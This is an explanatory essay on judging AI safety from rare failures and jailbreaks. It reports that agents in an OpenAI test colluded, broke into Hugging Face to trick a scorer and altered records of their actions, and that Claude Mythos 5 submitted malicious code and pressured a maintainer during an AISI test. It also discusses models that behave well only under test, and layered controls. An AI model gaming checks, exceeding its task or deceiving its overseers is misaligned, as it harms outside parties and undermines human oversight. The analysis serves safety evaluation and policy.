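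The forecasts covered sets at most about a thousand times larger than the test, but a billion real requests is a million times more than 1,000 test requests. The forecasts also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test. The method can detect failures only if some test requests come close to causing them. If a model always fails on one request in 10,000 and never on the rest, about 90% of 1,000-request samples will contain no failing request. Every measured harm rate in those samples is zero, so the method has nothing to extrapolate from.

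### Estimating very small probabilities

A closely related problem is low-probability estimation, which Wu and Hilton define in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) as calculating how often a model does something very rare over a stated input distribution. Plain sampling fails because the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

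Importance sampling is a standard statistical remedy. The evaluator draws requests from another distribution $G$, chosen to cause more failures, and gives each failure less weight to compensate:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure at }x]\right]$$

Here $D(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the probabilities of request $x$ under the two distributions, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failures make up one in a billion draws from $D$ and one in ten from $G$, the failures drawn from $G$ have an average weight of one in 100 million. Choosing $G$ is difficult because if it rarely produces some kind of failure, the evaluator will probably miss that kind and underestimate the total failure rate.

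*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Its method splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If $s(x)$ is a score for how close the model is to the rare output, and $\ell_1<\dots<\ell_K$ are increasing levels of that score, then

$$\Pr[s(x)\ge \ell_K]=\Pr[s(x)\ge \ell_1]\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s(x)\ge \ell_k \mid s(x)\ge \ell_{k-1}]$$

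Nine steps with a probability of 10% each have a combined probability of one in a billion, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step. The paper also proposes a new way to score such estimates, because on an ordinary scale, mistaking $10^{-9}$ for $10^{-5}$ is an error of only about 0.00001, even though the estimate is off by a factor of 10,000.

Both papers study whether a model would output one particular token next, which a computer can check instantly. Deciding whether a long series of actions amounts to a disaster is much harder. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during that training, which could otherwise produce an unsafe model with a low estimate.

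### The alignment argument

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, gives another reason to look beyond averages. Training shapes a model's behavior on its training inputs. Two models can behave identically on all of those inputs and on every test, yet differ on an input neither has received.

Worst-case and average-case behavior could differ greatly if a capable system has goals that its developers did not intend. Such a system might behave well in tests because bad behavior would lead the developers to correct it. It might behave differently when it has an opportunity that no test offered, such as control of important computers. The input that triggers the failure would be rare, but a failure on that input would do the most damage. The system would get a perfect score on a test of typical requests, and if it produced no near misses, a forecast based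 on them would predict no failures.

Alignment researchers often distinguish malign failures, in which a system applies its abilities to a harmful end, from benign ones, in which it is incompetent. Most failures on strange inputs are probably benign, and nonsensical output is rarely catastrophic. Malign failures may also be easier to find than benign ones. Training develops only abilities that the model uses during training, so a competent malign failure would have to draw on parts of the model that were active during training. Researchers who understood those parts might discover the problem without finding the input that triggers it. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the largest models.

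In *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies worst-case reasoning to training methods. He calls a system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He looks for training methods where nobody can tell "any plausible story" of how they would produce such a system. This standard covers uncertainty about both how neural networks learn and what inputs a finished model will receive. Christiano says this is a much higher bar than relying on favorable facts about neural networks.

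### Different reasons for assuming the worst

People who assume the worst about AI can have quite different reasons, and the right reply depends on which one they have.

| Reason for assuming the worst | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Someone or something is searching for the failure | Evidence that there is no search, or that it would not succeed |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | Evidence that good outcomes are common |
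| Many unlikely failures add up | A low estimate of their combined probability |
| A solution for the hardest case also works in easier ones | Evidence that the hardest case has no solution |
| Work on bad scenarios makes the most difference | Evidence that work on other scenarios would achieve more |

The first three are claims about what will happen, and the last two are reasons for choosing a research problem. A person can accept those reasons and still expect things to go well. Cryptographers, for example, design systems as if someone were reading every message, although usually nobody is.

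The rarity of a failure is reassuring only if nothing is searching for that failure. Training does not aim to produce a dangerous model, so if only a tiny share of the models it could produce are dangerous, it will probably not produce one. Rarity offers little protection against a model that already has harmful goals, because that model may look for the one harmful action in a million that its developers forgot to block.

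### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent can search for weaknesses without having a hidden plan. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were communicating on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

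Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A test made up only of solvable tasks would have missed most of this behavior. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so short tests would have missed some of it too.

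The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 that were on the board well before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. A forecast that treated their failures as independent would have been badly wrong, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Testing agents one at a time could not have revealed this failure, because it depended on the group.

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario". A research prototype that it never intended to release accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. But a hundredfold reduction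 might not be enough to prevent such an attack in a product with many more users than the test had agents.

The incident is only partial evidence for the alignment argument. The agents searched for ways around their limits, and some altered the records of their own actions. But in the cases METR examined, they did this to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they described their intentions openly in their written reasoning. There had also been warning signs. Agents had used a similar message board during training in May, and in late June staff using a monitoring tool found suspicious activity from the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

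### Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test

The second incident also happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

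The conditions were unusual. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately provided internet access and turned off the cyber safeguards. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

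The failure occurred in nine of 43 runs under these conditions (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), but this combination of conditions is rare in ordinary use. Suppose one ordinary task in 100,000 put an agent in a similar position, and the agent then misbehaved 21% of the time. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would reveal the problem only about 2% of the time, but 100 million tasks would produce about 200 incidents. To find failures like this before release, evaluators have to create the unusual conditions on purpose, for example by giving agents tasks they cannot complete.

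The model may have treated the people it targeted as part of the simulation. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulated environment. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model what it considers harmful is therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will do. Models from other developers showed similar results, although the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

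A failure rate depends heavily on which cases the evaluator counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the four incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which puts the rate for all four at about one in 120 million. Neither rate estimates how often such incidents occur in customers' use, because the transcripts include many tests and training runs.

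### Which failures need a worst-case standard?

The main objection to worst-case standards is that no developer can meet them. Nobody can test every input, and the impossibility results described earlier limit what training and filters can guarantee. Trying to block every conceivable failure would also make a model refuse many harmless requests. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search may find failures too rare to ever occur in practice.

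The usual reply is that only catastrophic failures warrant such a strict standard. The table shows how the standard might vary for a hypothetical service with a billion requests a day.

| Type of failure | Number the developer will tolerate | Highest acceptable rate | Clean tests needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rude or useless reply | A million a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Important file deleted | 100 a day | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
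| Catastrophe | One in 1,000 years | 1 in 365 trillion | About 1,100 trillion |

Ordinary testing is enough to catch rude replies, and a large developer could perhaps do enough of it to catch file deletions. No developer could do enough to catch catastrophic failures, so the developer has to make sure the model can't cause a catastrophe, whatever it does. After its own incident, AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. Limiting what an agent can reach, or requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions, need not make it refuse more harmless questions.

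OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls that work independently of one another. If each of three controls misses 1% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. If a tenth of the actions that get past the first control also get past the other two, the rate is one in 1,000. Agents that search for weaknesses and share what they find make the higher rate more realistic.

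The reply also depends on developers being able to recognize catastrophic actions in advance. They can easily do so for an action such as launching a weapon, but submitting code to a software project is harder to classify because it is routine unless the code is malicious. In such cases a human or automated monitor has to judge the agent's purpose, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the invalid justifications models give for their actions could make this harder.

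## Is one successful jailbreak enough to call a model unsafe?

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide whether to withdraw the model, repair its safeguards or do nothing. The right choice depends on how much harm the jailbreak makes possible and on the drawbacks of each response. A reported jailbreak is also evidence about the safeguards as a whole, but it is weak evidence if testers find jailbreaks in well-protected models too.

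Let $U$ mean that a model's safeguards are inadequate for its intended release, and let $E$ be the tester's finding. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr[U\mid E]}{\Pr[\text{not }U\mid E]}=\frac{\Pr[U]}{\Pr[\text{not }U]}\times\frac{\Pr[E\mid U]}{\Pr[E\mid \text{not }U]}$$

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate. If experts find some bypass in every inadequate model and in 95% of adequate ones, finding one raises that chance only to 21%. A universal jailbreak found within an hour could be much stronger evidence. If experts would find one that quickly in 60% of inadequate models and 5% of adequate ones, the chance rises to 75%.

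### The Fable 5 case

The US government faced a decision of this kind in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as "safe for general use", and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

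On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without an export license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not force the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

On June 26, Lutnick let approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

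In return, Anthropic committed to detecting and addressing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

### What officials did not explain

The dates, the order and the existence of a bypass are well documented, but the government's reasons are much less clear. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

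The two reports are compatible. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. His order also covered people from every foreign country, although the rule concerns only specific countries. Restricting access by nationality is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since the jailbreak would work just as well for a US citizen.

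David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Sacks and Anthropic may have been describing the same exploit demonstration, but officials released no technical evidence that would settle how serious it was.

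A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If the company's response led to the order, the case doesn't show that the government considers a jailbreak alone sufficient grounds.

Officials explained the return of the models just as briefly. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", the risk that the technology would reach prohibited users, and concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate on Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".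 If that is right, the government's testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, whose failure had apparently prompted the order.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of a public standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposed that the government publish how severe a bug must be to count as a national-security emergency rather than a bug to patch. It also proposed that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government presents new evidence.

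An executive order of June 2 had already called for a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models before release. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, that even the list of models it covers was uncertain. Developers therefore had no public standard for predicting whether another narrow bypass would lead to another withdrawal.

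### Should any bypass disqualify a dangerous model?

The argument for a strict rule starts with the damage a single attacker could do. If a model can help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, one working jailbreak may be enough, and the person who finds it can share it. A jailbreak also shows that the developer overlooked something, so there may be other unreported weaknesses. And under a strict rule, regulators don't have to guess how many attackers there are or how skilled they are.

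Sacks's position comes closest to the rule that any bypass disqualifies any dangerous model, since he thought Anthropic should have fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model. But his claim was narrower, because he was talking about one flaw that he considered grave. The administration did not apply a general rule either. Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

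Anthropic counters that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Test results support this prediction, since all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard have been jailbroken. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and Amazon got past Fable 5's filters. Newer models would fail too, since Gray Swan got past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards in 1.4% of single attempts.

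A rule that called a model unsafe only if it had a universal jailbreak would be less sweeping. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 on June 30, so Fable 5 would have been the only one of those four models to pass then.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, which is also incomplete. If every model fails a safety standard, the standard may be too strict, or the models may be too dangerous to release. Developers could also offer a dangerous model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block models that third-party assessors find unacceptably risky. He and the administration seem to agree that some findings should stop a release, but to disagree about which ones.

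The strict rule can also penalize caution. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block the first two, which include writing ransomware and developing exploits. It also deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. This safety margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through.

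Anthropic says Amazon's technique only got the model to answer requests within the margin. Without that margin, the model would have been allowed to answer those requests, and Amazon would have had no bypass to report. If safety were judged by counting every bypass, the less cautious product would be rated safer.

Whether the bypass was this minor depends on what attackers could already do without Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, also found these flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. These comparisons are good evidence about the answers Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence about what a more ambitious attacker could have obtained with the same technique.

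### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A severity scale lets developers and governments respond differently to jailbreaks of different severity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed such a scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, lists its three dimensions as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws.

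After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a similar draft that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions.

| Dimension | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
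| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Output that significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | One technique that works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? | A technique that is already public |

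The assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level. They can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, for example when the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have counted as serious. If the same jailbreak led a model to do the same thing today, it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

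By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything it unlocked, and higher if Sacks is right. The scale can't resolve that disagreement, but it narrows it to whether other available tools produce equally useful results, which testers can check.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it helps attackers beyond what other available models offer can understate the risk from all the models together. Suppose five developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. A jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can get from the other four, so all five jailbreaks could receive low scores even though the five models together have made attacks much easier. Scores for individual jailbreaks therefore can't replace an assessment of the total risk.

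The result also depends on who grades the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale but object that developers grade reports about their own models, often by secret rules. A developer that advertises its resistance to attack has a reason to give low grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on how long repairs take.

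### Attacker effort against response time

Writing a safety case lets developers decide in advance which findings would change their minds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the risk from a system is acceptable. Its template, which concerns cyber capabilities, divides the main claim into more specific ones and connects each to test results. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't do the tasks a particular kind of attack requires.

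In a safety case for safeguards, a developer can instead accept that the model is dangerous and argue that attackers won't get enough help from it. As described earlier, AISI and its collaborators proposed estimating how much safeguards slow an attacker down, which the developer can compare with the time it needs to detect and repair a jailbreak. One jailbreak then undermines the safety case only if it contradicts one of the developer's claims. If the developer claimed that experts would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, finding one in 7 hours would refute that claim, but a bypass that unlocks a single harmless task would not.

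Suppose an attacker needs $u$ days of help from the model to complete a harmful project. The developer takes $d$ days to notice a working jailbreak and $f$ days to block it. A single jailbreak is not enough for the attacker if

$$d+f<u$$

If the attacker needs a further jailbreak after each repair, and each takes $a$ days to find, the total time is

$$u+a\left\lceil\frac{u}{d+f}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With $u=30$, $d=3$, $f=4$ and $a=10$, the attacker needs five jailbreaks and 80 days. If the developer cut its response time from seven days to two, the attacker would need 15 jailbreaks and 180 days. The developer has then made the attack much slower without making any individual jailbreak harder to find.

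The argument works only for projects that need the model's help over a long period. An attacker who knows what to ask could collect a month's worth of answers in an afternoon. Hacking can also be fast, as in the suspected ShinyHunters intrusion, which took about three hours. A seven-day response might be quick enough to stop a slow laboratory project, but it would come too late to stop an attack like that.

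### What developers and GovAI ask of safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for a robustness requirement. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), each Forum member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In each framework, the developer sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

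This structure determines when a model needs safeguards, but the developer still has to decide how robust those safeguards must be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

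Disagreements would be easier to settle if developers promised a numerical level of resistance. For example, outsiders could check a promise that five experts with 40 hours each would find no jailbreak that works on more than half of a stated set of requests. If a developer promised only "strong protection" and an expert found a jailbreak in 7 hours, the developer could say that the protection had worked or that it had failed. FAR.AI's minimum standard instead relies on a list of defenses, which is easier to verify but doesn't guarantee any particular level of resistance.

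For biological misuse, GovAI recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for harmless requests that the safeguards block. It wants them to report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward, since some jailbreaks ruin its accuracy.

GovAI also wants requirements to become stricter as a model offers more help with biological harm, even while the model stays in the same tier of its developer's framework. When someone finds a new weakness, developers would report how they reassessed the safeguards. Vetted scientists could get less restricted access under closer oversight. GovAI sketches how evaluators might combine the results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against particular kinds of attacker. A jailbreak that only a well-funded team could find might then disqualify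 a model from a higher level but not from a lower one.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The same jailbreak can be irrelevant to one decision and decisive for another.

| Decision | Most useful measures | What one jailbreak should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for an office | Harm on ordinary tasks, over-refusal, resistance to prompt injection | Usually little, unless outsiders can use it against the office |
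| Releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge | Best result of skilled attackers within a stated budget, accuracy after a jailbreak, response time | Stop or restrict the release if it is broad and gives accurate help |
| Patching a reported flaw | Severity, success of the technique and its variations after the patch, new false alarms | Set the urgency of the repair |

An office manager mostly needs a model that does its work without damaging files or refusing reasonable requests. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index partly to help people choose models, but the index measures refusals. A company that uses agents should also check how often they cheat or make harmful mistakes. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions matters little if no employee would use it. Prompt injection matters more, because anyone who can send the office an email can try it. A company with many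 programmers might also care that Fable 5's new classifier interrupts routine debugging more often.

A developer releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge can't rely on most users being honest, since one malicious user who succeeds could do enormous harm. The developer needs skilled attackers to test the exact version it plans to offer, adapting their methods to its defenses. If they find a universal jailbreak that leaves the model accurate, the developer has good reason to delay the release or limit it to vetted researchers until new tests fail to find another. A narrow bypass that reveals textbook material is a much weaker reason to wait.

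After someone reports a flaw in a released model, the developer also has to decide whether to suspend the model during the repair. Suppose that attackers will discover the flaw after $D$ days and then cause expected harm $h$ per day, that the repair takes $T$ days, and that suspension costs users $b$ per day, measured on the same scale as the harm. If $T$ is greater than $D$, suspending the model is better when

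$$h\,(T-D)>b\,T$$

If the technique is already public, $D$ is zero and suspension is worthwhile whenever $h$ exceeds $b$. If attackers need 20 days to find it and the repair takes 30, suspension is worthwhile only if $h$ is more than three times $b$. If the repair takes only 14 days, the developer can finish it before the harm begins. Blocking only the affected kind of request lowers $b$, which makes a partial suspension worthwhile for less serious flaws.

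In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic in effect argued that $h$ was close to zero, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The government evidently thought $h$ was higher but published no estimate.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% helps in judging the patch, but it applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and an attacker might find a variation that works more often. Because an attacker can retry, the content of the answers that still get through matters as much as the percentage. Anthropic says those few answers aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker.

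Developers can fix only the flaws they know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programs. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, but researchers who report jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons must join a program and sign a confidentiality agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a universal jailbreak produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.
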